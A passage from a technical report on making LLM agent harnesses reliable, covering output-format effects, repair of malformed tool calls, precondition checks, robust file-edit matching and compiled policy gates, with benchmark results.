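Lee and colleagues separated the effect of instructing a model to use a format from the effect of masking. They gave ten models writing tasks and problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free text with four formats. On the reasoning problems, the instruction lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant change, 36 already had one with the instruction alone.

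Some losses from masking were larger than the averages. When answering mathematics questions in JSON, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points without masking and 12.7 with it, and SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 without it and 22.8 with it. These results don't necessarily contradict the proof, because Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning and gave credit for a correct answer inside broken JSON. A harness can't run broken JSON, so masking would compare better there.

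On average, the instruction did not lower the scores of three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. When masking enforced JSON, they did at least as well as with free text in eight of nine comparisons. Other formats were riskier, and GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when masking enforced XML.

For a shop that uses a current closed model and JSON tool calls, the loss of accuracy is therefore probably negligible. It is worth testing for if the shop runs a small open-weight model. Even then, these experiments probably overstate the loss, because the models had to solve hard problems inside the format, while a refund call has three short arguments and the agent can reason before writing it.

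Reasoning before formatting also recovered most of the loss in the experiments. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote texts directly in LaTeX, a typesetting format, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely and then converted the result. Some developers add a "reasoning" field to the schema for the same purpose, but Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

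Taking the formatting away from the model altogether is riskier. In one of Zhou and Chan's configurations, the model wrote only a compact code, and ordinary software rebuilt the JSON record from it. Token use fell by about two thirds with the OpenAI and Gemini models, but accuracy dropped from about 86% to 58% with OpenAI and 63% with Gemini. With Llama, only 53% of the rebuilt records were valid and 23% named the right category.

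However, the compact code may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Another configuration still had the models write full JSON but used about half the usual number of tokens, and its accuracy with OpenAI and Gemini also fell to about 61%. Shorter instructions could explain both drops, but Zhou and Chan did not test the parts of each configuration separately.

### Repairing a malformed call

A harness still receives malformed calls when a tool is outside strict mode, a model runs without masking, or an output stops too early. Ordinary code can repair many of these calls by parsing the output, closing open brackets, unwrapping arguments that arrive as JSON strings, converting types, filling in defaults and validating the result. The order matters because each step needs the structure the previous one produces.

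At every step, some corrections have only one possible result and others are guesses.

| Step | One possible result | A guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Remove a code fence around the call, or a stray comma before a closing bracket | Choose between two different calls in one output |
| Close brackets | Add the final `}` after a complete last value | Complete a value that stops midway |
| Unwrap strings | Decode `"[\"A1\"]"` where the schema requires a list | Decode text that only looks like JSON |
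| Convert types | Turn `"2"` into `2` | Turn `"1,250"` into a number |
| Fill defaults | Use a default that the schema declares | Use the currency that most customers pay in |

Models sometimes put single quotes around strings, as Python does, where JSON requires double quotes. Replacing every single quote would also change the apostrophe in "customer's" and break a valid value, so the parser has to distinguish quotes that enclose a string from apostrophes inside it.

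Adding missing closing brackets is dangerous when the output hit its token limit. If the text stops at `"amount": 25`, adding a bracket produces a valid call that refunds 25 euros, but the model may have been about to write 250. The provider reports why the model stopped, so the harness can tell a cut-off call from one that only lacks a bracket. Anthropic recommends retrying a cut-off response with a higher limit.

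A string should be unwrapped only if the schema requires a list or an object there. A customer's message might contain JSON, which should remain text in a text field.

Converting arguments to text is safer than converting text to other types, because it requires no guess about what the model meant. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026), a benchmark for sales agents, converts every simple argument, such as a number or a true/false value, to text before the environment checks the call. However, `25` and `25.0` may become different texts, and a later comparison could treat them as different values. The benchmark's harness rejects calls with a broken structure or an unknown tool name before any tool runs, without trying to repair them, and leaves no tool event in the log. A well-formed call that breaks a rule is instead logged as a failed action, and the agent receives an error. Recording these failures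 differently lets a developer see whether an agent has trouble with the format or with the rules.

Defaults need care even when the schema declares them. If the default refund amount is the full price of the order, a call that omits the field will refund everything. Such a field should usually be required in a write call. A harness that uses OpenAI's strict mode must also treat `null` as a missing value, or the default will never apply.

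The final validation should use the original schema, including any limits that strict mode left out. Passing it proves only that the repaired call has a valid form, so the harness should log the original next to the repair. If the call still fails, the harness can drop it or ask the model to revise it. (Benchmarks use similar conversions when they compare calls with a reference, but there a bad conversion changes a score and not a payment.)

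### Two amounts from one string

A rule that reads the comma in the refund call's `"25,00"` as a decimal point produces 25.00, and a rule that deletes commas produces 2500. Both results are numbers, so both pass the final validation.

In this case a careful rule can find the right answer, because a thousands separator is followed by three digits and the comma in "25,00" is followed by only two. But "1,250" could mean 1.25 or 1,250, and nothing in the text shows which is meant.

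The correct conversion also depends on the unit. If the tool expected whole cents, the rule that deletes commas would happen to give the right value, 2500. A developer who changes the field from euros to cents therefore has to change the conversion too.

A shop that writes all its prices in one format can set a rule in advance and test it. Otherwise, the harness should return an error message with the expected format, as the refund tool did at the start of this report. That requires another model call, which costs far less than a mistaken refund of 2,500 euros. Comparing the amount with the order's price would also expose the mistake, but it requires the order record as well as the schema.

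### Where a toolkit puts these checks

Developers can write these steps into their own harness or use ready-made parts. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) presents ten such parts, released as open source by IBM Research. Each attaches to one stage of an agent's work, such as preparing the prompt, checking a call before it runs or reviewing a tool's result. According to Wright and colleagues, common frameworks such as LangChain already offer hooks for retries and fallbacks but generally leave developers to detect wrong calls themselves.

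A component called Refraction validates and fixes the syntax of calls. Another, SPARC, checks pending actions. It receives the conversation, the tool descriptions and the pending call, and makes three kinds of check:

- Fixed rules look for unknown tools, unknown or missing arguments, wrong types and other violations of the schema.
- One or more language models judge whether the tool suits the request, whether the values come from the conversation, and whether earlier steps are missing.
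- A conversion check looks for mismatched units and formats, such as dates and currencies, and converts them to what the tool expects.

If SPARC rejects the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the type of problem, the evidence and a suggested correction. Developers can call SPARC from their own Python code or install it in a gateway between the agent and its tools, which leaves the agent's code unchanged. They should test how SPARC reads an amount such as "1,250" before it converts any payments.

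Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on the airline tasks of τ-bench with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The share of tasks solved in a single run rose from 47.0% to 48.5%. The share solved in all four runs, written pass^4, rose from 26% to 30%, or from 13 to 15 of the 50 tasks. Differences this small could be due to chance. They also ran all of SPARC's checks together, so there is no separate figure for the rules and conversions that deal with form.

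## Checking a pending action against the environment

A well-formed call can still rest on a false assumption. `issue_refund(order_id="4711", amount=25.00, currency="EUR")` is correct only if order 4711 exists, the shop has not refunded it yet, and the customer paid at least 25 euros. Each of these is a *precondition*, a fact about the environment that must hold for the action to work as intended. A precondition check tests them before the harness runs the call.

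Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run shell commands. Many of their preconditions follow from the command itself. For example, a command that reads a file needs the file to exist. But nothing in the text of `issue_refund` shows that a second refund would be wrong, so the shop's developer has to write that precondition by hand. *ToolGate* (2026) applies precondition checks to tool calls in general, and they account for 17.6% of its rejections. The most common reason was an invented argument. Agents also skipped required steps, such as getting permission before trying to change a file.

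### Turning an action into testable facts

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, describe a checker that derives preconditions from a coding agent's actions automatically. For an action *a* in a state *s*, they define the set of violated assumptions as

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

Here φ(a) is the set of facts that the action assumes, and ψ(p, s) is the result of testing fact *p* in the current state *s*. StateMirror flags the action if H(a, s) contains at least one fact. Every test is a read-only *probe*, so the check cannot change anything.

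Suppose the agent proposes a Python script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`. StateMirror parses the script and extracts two requirements: the package `dvc` can be imported, and it provides `DVC`. The first is met. StateMirror then checks the package's `__init__.py` file and finds that it neither defines `DVC` nor imports it from another file, so it flags the action and names the missing symbol. Without the check, Python would have raised an import error.

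The checker handles a file path the same way, but it also needs the current folder. If the agent proposes `python reproduce.py` while in `/repo`, StateMirror extracts the requirement that `/repo` and `/repo/reproduce.py` must both exist. It finds the folder but not the file, so it flags the action. The type of operation matters too, because a command that creates a file needs only the folder to exist.

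Some facts can't be checked before a script runs, such as the existence of a file whose name the script computes while running. StateMirror leaves out any fact whose value it can't determine from the code, and if a probe is inconclusive, it lets the fact pass and records the uncertainty. A checker therefore needs to be able to return true, false or unknown. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the same three results for checks that run after a call, because some systems take a while to show a change they have already made.

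Allowing an action when some of its preconditions are unknown reduces false alarms, and it is a sensible default when a wrong assumption leads to a clean failure. For example, a missing file raises an error, and the agent tries something else. It is a bad default for a refund, which could be paid twice. If it is unclear whether the shop has already paid, the harness should check before it runs the call.

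### How often coding agents assume something false

Shan and colleagues measured how common these faults are in 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on real bug reports from Python projects. Of 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (7.9%) were based on a false assumption. At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones.

| What the call got wrong | Share of faulty calls |
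|---|---|
| Files, paths or the current folder | 43.3% |
| Python packages, modules or the names in them | 41.9% |
| The tool's arguments or the state of the editor | 14.7% |
| Versions of installed software | 0.04% |

Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 cases in which the agent made a bad call. When the agent later got the intended command to work, it needed a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of cases, it never retried the command successfully. Those runs continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing, although the bad call may not have caused the failure.

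The problem is probably smaller today than it looks, for two reasons. SWE-agent's own editor had already rejected about half of the 9,595 calls, so a new checker would have had less to add there, and the recovery figures exclude those calls. The models are also old. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* reports that the collection of runs that Shan and colleagues sampled came from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, both released in 2024. When Shan and colleagues later ran StateMirror alongside a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, StateMirror found confirmed faults in only 1.2% of the actions it checked.

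Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the code editor Cursor treats a model's attempt to read a missing file as an expected error, and raises an alert only if the model makes unusually many such errors.

### What StateMirror catches and what it misses

Shan and colleagues tested the checker on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators had labelled 1,401 of them as faulty. To judge each action fairly, the researchers replayed all earlier edits to rebuild the project as it stood just before that action.

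StateMirror's precision was 0.940, meaning that 94% of the actions it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines precision *P* with recall *R* (the share of faulty actions that it flagged), was 0.817. Since F1 = 2PR / (P + R), these two figures determine the recall:

R = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = 0.817 × 0.940 / (1.880 − 0.817) ≈ 0.72

StateMirror thus caught 1,011 faulty actions and missed 390, or 28%.

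Almost all the misses arose before any probe ran. In 288 of the 390 misses, StateMirror failed to extract the relevant fact from the code or command, or to reconstruct a file it needed. Typical examples are assumptions hidden in a library function's arguments or a command's options. Wrong probe answers and related guard rules caused only 13 misses. Following a script's imports one or two levels deeper hardly helped. At two levels, StateMirror caught 8 more faulty actions but raised 11 more false alarms.

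Recall was even lower, at 0.532, on faulty calls from runs that ended in success. Many of these errors, such as a missing attribute on an object created at runtime, depended on what a program did while running, so a checker that only reads files can't detect them.

Shan and colleagues also asked three language models to judge the same actions. The best by F1, Qwen3.7 Plus, scored 0.604 and took a median of 17.7 seconds per action. StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, though one check in twenty took more than 0.3 seconds. The accuracy comparison is less informative than the speed comparison, partly because the models saw a summary of the project and could not look anything up. F1 is also easy to score well on when most of the test cases are faulty. A program that flagged every action would have scored 0.717, higher than all three models. The comparison does show that asking a model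 without access to the files is a poor substitute for checking the files themselves.

StateMirror raised false alarms on 64 of the 1,107 sound actions in the test set, or 5.8%. The cause was often a file that the action itself would create, or text that only looked like a path. When StateMirror checked 3,829 actions alongside the newer model, it raised 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged actions failed when the harness ran them. At the test set's rate, it would have raised about 220 false alarms on those 3,829 actions.

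The test set was harder than live use because Shan and colleagues collected all 2,508 of its actions by searching for signs of failure, so even the sound actions came from places where something seemed to have gone wrong. The live figure of at most four false alarms, about 0.1%, is therefore a better guide to everyday use. Using the break-even formula above and the repair rate below, the check would be worthwhile even if only about 0.15% of actions were faulty and every false alarm led to a wrong action.

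### What a warning changes

To test whether agents could act on StateMirror's warnings, Shan and colleagues gave them 100 faulty actions, each with the warning but no error message from a real run. In 95 cases, the replacement no longer contained the flagged fault, though seven of those replacements introduced a new one. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a missing name with a similar one that the package didn't offer either.

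In live use, the harness stops an action flagged by StateMirror only if the false fact concerns something the action cannot work without, such as the program to be run or a file to be read. It lets other flagged actions run because they may be deliberate. For example, an agent may run a test with a missing dependency to see what breaks. Under this rule, the agent's first replacement action ran successfully in 45 of 46 live cases.

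The most informative experiment covers whole tasks. StateMirror found a fault worth blocking in 79 of 475 runs with Qwen3.8-27B. Shan and colleagues replayed each of these runs up to the faulty action, blocked it, and let the agent continue. They compared the result with the original run, in which the action had gone ahead.

| Average per task | Action allowed | Action blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
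| Agent time | 739.2 s | 622.7 s | −15.8% |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 | −11.8% |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 | none |

The savings apply only to the runs with a fault. Spread over all 475 runs, they come to about 19 seconds and 16,000 tokens per run, assuming the other runs would not change. Shan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the averages, and they used one fairly small model on one kind of task.

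The check probably saved time without solving more tasks because missing files and failed imports usually produce clean failures, which agents are good at recovering from. Similarly, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that agents operating business software from a command line had similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks. However, Heule and Katz report that errors left in the conversation make a model's later decisions worse, so preventing them should eventually raise the success rate. Seventy-nine tasks are too few to rule out a small effect of this kind.

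### Shell commands: exact tests and incomplete references

A check is more useful if it prevents silent failures, but these are hard to count because nothing reports them. Althoubi specified the correct effect of each action before running anything, so that any deviation could be counted. The study covers shell commands and code edits.

Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a public collection of command-line help pages and altered them to produce four equally large groups of invalid ones: commands with a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option (such as `--colour` for a program that does not support it), or an invalid short option. The checker has the shell parse each command without executing it, checks whether the program is installed, and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text.

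All 198 false alarms, the 10.0% of valid commands mentioned earlier, came from the option test. The other two tests can't reject a valid command in this experiment because they check the property that makes a command valid. For example, the shell won't run a command that its own parser rejects. The option test relies on a program's help text, so it flags a working option if the help text omits it or the extraction fails to recognise it.

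The checker's detection rate averaged 95.8% across four groups of altered commands. It caught every nonexistent program and every syntax error, and 91.6% of the invalid options in each of the other two groups. But Althoubi had confirmed that the altered commands were invalid by using the same parser, program lookup and kind of help text that the checker relies on. This overlap guaranteed the perfect scores, and the 91.6% mostly reflects the share of programs whose help text software can read (about 91%). The test did not include an agent's real mistakes, such as choosing a valid option that does the wrong thing.

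The checker lowered its false alarms to 7.0% by abstaining on options with one dash and several letters. These are ambiguous because `-rn` usually means `-r` and `-n` together, while `-name` in the `find` command is a single option. Abstaining did not reduce detection, but only because none of the invalid commands contained an invalid option of this form. It would probably let some real errors through.

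Althoubi suggests handling each test according to how reliable it is. A failed parse or a missing program blocks the command, while a suspicious option only produces a warning. Even the exact tests have gaps, since the program lookup misses shortcuts that a user has defined in the shell. A harness should treat those cases as unknown.

### Why line-number edits fail silently

Edits to files show most clearly how the design of a tool determines whether a mistake is visible. Suppose an agent reads these lines in the shop's refund code:

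```python
11      check_period(order)
12      pay(order, amount)
```

It wants to cap the payment at the order's price, so it asks the harness to replace line 12 with `pay(order, min(amount, order.price))`. In the meantime, another edit has added a line at the top of the file. Everything has moved down by one, and line 12 now holds the period check. After the edit, the code reads:

```python
12      pay(order, min(amount, order.price))
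13      pay(order, amount)
```

The shop now pays twice and no longer checks the refund period. The file is still valid Python, and the edit tool reports success. The agent may well have made the other edit itself, if it planned both changes after reading the file once.

If the agent had instead quoted the two old lines and supplied their replacement, the harness would have found the old lines at their new position. If someone had rewritten those lines, the harness would have found no match and returned an error. The quoted text works as a precondition because the harness can check that the file still contains what the agent expects. It can't check this from a line number alone, which doesn't record the expected text.

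Althoubi measured this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi wrote the correct final file, expressed the change in several formats, and then simulated *drift* by changing the code's indentation or shifting its lines.

| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name (without any drift) | 87.3% | 12.7% |
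| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |

A one-line shift was enough to produce the 99.1%. Function names failed even in an unchanged file, because a file can contain several functions with the same name. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) uses names that include the class, such as `SQLDeleteCompiler.as_sql`, which removes many of these collisions.

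The zeros in the table also depend on what the harness does when a quotation matches in two places. When Althoubi let it take the first match, exact quotations failed silently in 2.0% of cases. The silent failure rate for approximate matching rose from 2.3% to 39.3% when one edit changed several places at once, because each place then had less quoted text to identify it.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding-agent harnesses, which handle this in different ways. Claude Code and Mistral Vibe require an exact quotation, which must occur only once unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. OpenCode and Hermes try nine increasingly tolerant ways of matching, and accept similarity scores as low as 0.65 and 0.50 at some stages. They have extra safeguards, but Althoubi's results give reason to measure their rate of silent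 failures, which nobody has published. An earlier version of Mistral Vibe used approximate matching more safely, leaving the file unchanged and showing the agent the closest passage in the error message.

Barbaste and colleagues also found that the code for OpenCode's edit tool doesn't check whether the agent has read a file before editing it, even though the model is told in the tool's description that an edit will fail if it hasn't.

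Strict quotation makes an edit fail whenever the model doesn't reproduce the old text exactly. On a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, *CODESTRUCT* reports 0.8 failed edits per task for GPT-5 and 13 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. When edits referred to code by name instead, GPT-5's rate fell to 0.1. These failures do no damage, but each one requires another attempt.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Bölük (2026) proposes keeping line numbers but adding a way to check them. When the agent reads a file, each line comes with a short code computed from its content, such as `12:f1`. The agent cites the number and the code, and the harness rejects the edit if the line's content no longer produces that code. This check would almost certainly have caught the change to line 12 in the refund example. With two hexadecimal digits, a different line has the same code by chance about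 once in 256 times, and identical lines always share a code, so the method reduces silent failures but doesn't eliminate them. Bölük compared it with two other formats on 16 models and found that it matched or beat plain text replacement for most of them. The benchmark measured how well models can express a fix, and did not include files that changed without the agent's knowledge.

### Robust-Apply and the price of refusing

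Althoubi's own remedy, Robust-Apply, accepts approximate quotations only when there is little doubt about the place. It goes through an edit in this order:

1. If the quoted text is shorter than a minimum size, refuse the edit. An edit with only a line number stops here.
2. Look for an exact match, then for one that ignores spacing. If there is exactly one, apply the edit there.
3. Otherwise, find the two most similar passages in the file. Apply the edit to the best one only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.20.
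4. In all other cases, refuse and tell the agent why.

If the best passage has a similarity of 0.95 and the runner-up has 0.60, the edit goes ahead. If the runner-up has 0.93 instead, Robust-Apply rejects the edit because either passage could be the intended target. The same rule rejects edits that match exact duplicates, since two perfect matches have a margin of zero.

Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only 51% of single edits after drift, compared with 98% for plain approximate matching. Out of 1,000 such edits, approximate matching would corrupt about 23 files. Robust-Apply would prevent nearly all of that corruption, but it would also refuse roughly 470 edits that approximate matching would have applied correctly, or about 20 for each corrupted file avoided.

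After a refusal, the agent reads the file again and retries, which takes a step or two. A corrupted file does little harm if the project's tests expose it at once, and Althoubi recommends approximate matching in that case. If no reliable test covers the code, 20 extra retries are probably better than one hidden error in a payment function. The case for refusing is much stronger for edits that change several places at once.

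StateMirror and Robust-Apply thus handle uncertain cases in opposite ways. Both are right for their setting, because a command that StateMirror wrongly lets through will usually raise an error, while an edit applied in the wrong place usually won't.

It is still unknown how often real agents get into these situations. Althoubi generated all the errors artificially, and the only real model outputs in the study are 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, all valid. These outputs provide a little evidence about false alarms but none about how many real mistakes the checks would catch. The 99.1% is the chance of damage once a line number is out of date, and the study does not measure how often line numbers go out of date.

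### When every precondition holds

An action can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analysed 16,758 recorded runs of coding agents and compared each with a known correct fix. Among the more capable models, 60% to 69% of the failures on a standard set of Python tasks, with two widely used harnesses, came from runs in which the agent had found and edited the right functions. The files existed and the edits landed where they should, but the new code did not solve the problem. (On a second set of tasks in four programming languages, this share was a third or less, because agents more often failed to find the right place.)

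In five runs, the agent wrote the correct fix and then overwrote it with something worse. A precondition check would not stop such an edit, because the text to be replaced is where the agent says it is. Likewise, the refund for order 4711 can satisfy every precondition even if the refund period has expired or the customer wanted an exchange.

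## Checking a pending action against rules and the user's request

Most tools accept a well-formed call even if the company's policy forbids it or the customer never asked for it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline policy in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, states twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. If the agent overlooks such a rule, only a check in the harness can stop the cancellation.

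Developers can write these checks by hand. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), for example, runs read-only tests before each call. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that four such tests raised the share of airline tasks that GPT-4o mini solved from 29.6% to 42.0%. But someone has to write a test for every rule and revise it whenever the policy changes. Many newer systems therefore use *policy compilation*, in which a language model translates the written policy into checks once, before the agent starts work.

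### Turning a policy into code and questions

Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, or later if the item arrived damaged. A refund may not exceed the price paid, and the agent must state the details and wait for the customer to say yes. Some of these conditions depend on records and others on the conversation.

| Condition | Evidence | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30 days since delivery | Order record and today's date | Code |
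| Amount no higher than the price paid | Order record | Code |
| The item arrived damaged | Conversation | Yes/no question |
| The customer wants a refund, not an exchange | Conversation | Yes/no question |
| The customer said yes to these details | Conversation | Yes/no question |

A Boolean rule combines the results:

```
allowed = amount <= price_paid
          and (days_since_delivery <= 30 or arrived_damaged)
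          and wants_refund
          and confirmed
```

Suppose order 4711 arrived 41 days ago, and the customer writes that the mug was cracked and asks for a replacement. The agent proposes refunding the 25 euros the customer paid. The amount is fine, and the damage excuses the late request, but `wants_refund` and `confirmed` are false, so the check flags the call. The call would pass if the customer had asked for a refund and agreed to the amount. A checklist that required every item would still flag it, because 41 days is too late.

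Code should check dates and amounts because language models often get them wrong. Yu, Kim and Choi had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge about 160 write calls by airline and retail agents, and compared its verdicts with those of hand-written rules. The model and the rules disagreed on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the transcript showed that the model had a fact wrong. For example, it judged that four bookings made 23 hours earlier were outside a 24-hour cancellation window, and it approved six incorrect baggage charges. The rules were wrong in three cases, and nearly all the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy.

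### A real rule for cancelling flights

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a harness that combines code, questions and a Boolean rule in this way. Its compiler, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the policy and the tool schemas and writes 12 to 21 questions for each of the airline's write tools. One question for `cancel_reservation` is "Did the user actually request to cancel this reservation (not just inquire about it)?" A separate model call then writes the rule, which for `cancel_reservation` joins eight terms with `and`. Four terms require that no flight has departed, that the case meets at least one of the policy's conditions for cancelling, and that the customer requested the cancellation and confirmed its details. The other four require that the agent has identified the user, looked up the reservation, used the right reservation number and asked for the reason.

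The airline allows a cancellation if at least one of four conditions holds, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours. The compiler generated a question for each condition and a fifth question about whether any of them holds, and its rule uses only the fifth. The rule is logically sound, but answering that question requires checking four facts and doing a date calculation, although the compiler's instructions specified one fact per question and no computation.

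The code makes up for part of this. For each write tool, Opus also writes a Python function that reads the proposed arguments and all earlier tool results, and reports a violation only if it is certain from the records. A typical violation is cancelling an uninsured economy ticket that was booked 312 hours ago, on a flight the airline hasn't cancelled. If a record is missing or the answer depends on what the customer said, the function reports nothing.

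The compiler can then correct its code once. It reviews up to 16 logged calls that the code flagged, without labels showing which were correct, and fixes the mistakes it finds. On airline tasks not used in this step, the share of correct write calls that the code wrongly flagged fell from 11.3% to 1.4%.

A last filter drops any question that flags more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. That assumption may fail for a weak agent. The undefended agent that Yu and colleagues tested broke an airline rule in 66.3% of its write calls, most often by acting without the customer's confirmation. With logs like those, the filter could drop the question that catches the agent's most common violation.

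### Compiled rules that block the wrong calls

Code enforces even a badly written rule exactly, whereas a model judge may overlook it. Yu and colleagues used their compiler, NOMOS, with Gemma 4, an open 26-billion-parameter model, to turn the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into rules. Over five attempts per policy, it produced 79 candidate airline rules, 37% of which had structural defects, and 53 candidate retail rules, 13% of which did. After repairs, removal of duplicates and a majority vote across the attempts, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

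One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool. This blocked the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could get past the first step. NOMOS repairs this by listing the tools that can satisfy each condition and exempting them from the rule. It also removes rules that need an argument their tool doesn't have, and it limits confirmation rules to write calls so that the agent can look up a flight without asking for confirmation. These checks need only the rule, the tool schemas and two prepared tables. They are still needed when a larger model compiles the rules. A rule set compiled by a frontier model contained an airline rule that would have refused every call, because it required a login and the airline has no login tool.

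Structural tests can't show whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. One telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it requests payment, but the compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests *while* a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Developers can run this replay check without further model calls if recordings exist.

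With the surviving rules in place, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's write calls, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. The airline agent also carried out only a third as many writes. Its original rate of 66.3% assumes that every write needs a separate user confirmation; if one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the rate was 36.8%. Despite the refusals, the agent's chance of solving an airline task four times in a row (pass^4), estimated from five runs per task, rose from 21.2% to 34.4%. Success on retail tasks fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

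### How JevAct checks a proposal

At run time, JevAct adds two stages to the usual loop of proposing and executing.

1. **Propose.** The agent's model writes a message, which may contain tool calls.
2. **Trigger.** A write call triggers the *write gate*. A *hand-off*, in which the agent transfers the user to a person or gives up, can trigger the *hand-off check*. Everything else proceeds at once.
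3. **Check.** For a write call, the compiled code looks for violations in the tool records, and a judge answers the questions. The harness flags the call if the code finds a violation or the Boolean rule comes out false.
4. **Commit or revise.** The harness executes a message that passes. It discards a flagged one and asks the agent for another, with feedback that names the problem. The feedback disappears after that attempt, so old criticism does not pile up in the conversation.

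The judge is Kev-27B, a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and writes no text. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less. For example, if Kev gives a 30% chance that the customer wants a refund, `wants_refund` is true and the refund goes ahead. A dropped question also counts as "yes", and the harness treats a code crash as no violation. These defaults all make the call more likely to run, which keeps false alarms rare, but a shop might choose a stricter threshold for large refunds.

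The revision budget is two for write calls and one for hand-offs. Once the agent has used it up, the harness runs the next proposal without a check. This prevents endless loops, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden refund can get it through on the third try.

The hand-off check uses a compiled list of troubleshooting steps for each kind of problem. A step counts as open if the judge sees at least a 50% chance that the problem calls for it, and no more than a 50% chance that the user and the agent have already dealt with it. A particularly important instruction tells the compiler that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out. Without this instruction, the step "enable roaming" looked settled if the user had never mentioned travelling, so the agent did not have to ask.

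### Results on three benchmarks

*Think Before You Act* compares JevAct with a ReAct loop that uses the same agent model, with three runs per task. In the Telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the agent guides users through repairs on their own phones. The Airline tasks cover bookings, changes and cancellations. Scores for both depend mainly on the final state of the simulated environment. The third benchmark, the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), has no policy, so JevAct uses two general checks. One sends the agent back if it ends its turn when a tool error shows an unmet requirement that another tool could meet. The other flags a write call that the user didn't request and no error message indicated was needed.

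| Benchmark | Agent models | Change in tasks solved at least once (pass@3) | Change in tasks solved every time (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 8 | +0.9 to +37.7 points, average +16.0 | +6.1 to +41.2, average +16.9 |
| Airline | 6 | −2.0 to +16.0, average +5.0 | −4.0 to +10.0, average +3.0 |
| BFCL | 9 | −3.6 to +6.2, average +0.5 | +0.1 to +9.6, average +3.2 |

The Telecom gains are the most consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.5% of the tasks in all three runs with ReAct and 80.7% with JevAct. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the comparison, improved from 74.6% to 82.5%. On Airline, two of the six models became less reliable, though with only 50 tasks, one task changes the score by two percentage points. On BFCL, reliability improved for every model, but the number of tasks solved at least once fell for five of the nine.

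The Telecom gain, however, depends on which model simulates the user. It appeared with GPT-4.1 but not with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of tasks solved every time changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). The developers had also revised the hand-off checklist after reviewing results, which may have tailored it to these tasks.

With Kev-9B as the judge, Opus 4.6 solved 97.4% of the Telecom tasks every time, almost 17 percentage points more than with the larger Kev-27B. Yet the two judges made the same decision on 97.0% of 609 identical hand-offs, and Kev-9B was no more accurate. This is another reason for caution, because it suggests that much of the variation in scores comes from how the conversations happen to unfold.

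### Which part of the gate does the work

A smaller experiment with GPT-4.1 on Airline separates the parts of the write gate. Each configuration ran only once.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Flags per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no gate | 50.0% | none |
| Full gate | 72.0% | 0.38 |
| Code only | 68.0% | 0.28 |
| Questions only | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| Full gate, one revision instead of two | 68.0% | 0.32 |
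| Every write call flagged once | 50.0% | 1.00 |

Code alone accounts for most of the improvement. The full gate solved only two more tasks, too few to show that the questions add anything to the code. The 22-point gain is probably also high, because the same gate raised GPT-4.1's average success rate by only 13 points, from 52.0% to 65.3%, over the three runs of the main comparison.

The last row controls for the effect of making the agent think again, whether or not a flag is justified. That effect doesn't explain the gate's benefit for GPT-4.1. In a further test with gpt-oss-120b as the user, flagging every write call once raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs only from 26% to 28%, while the full gate raised it to 40%.

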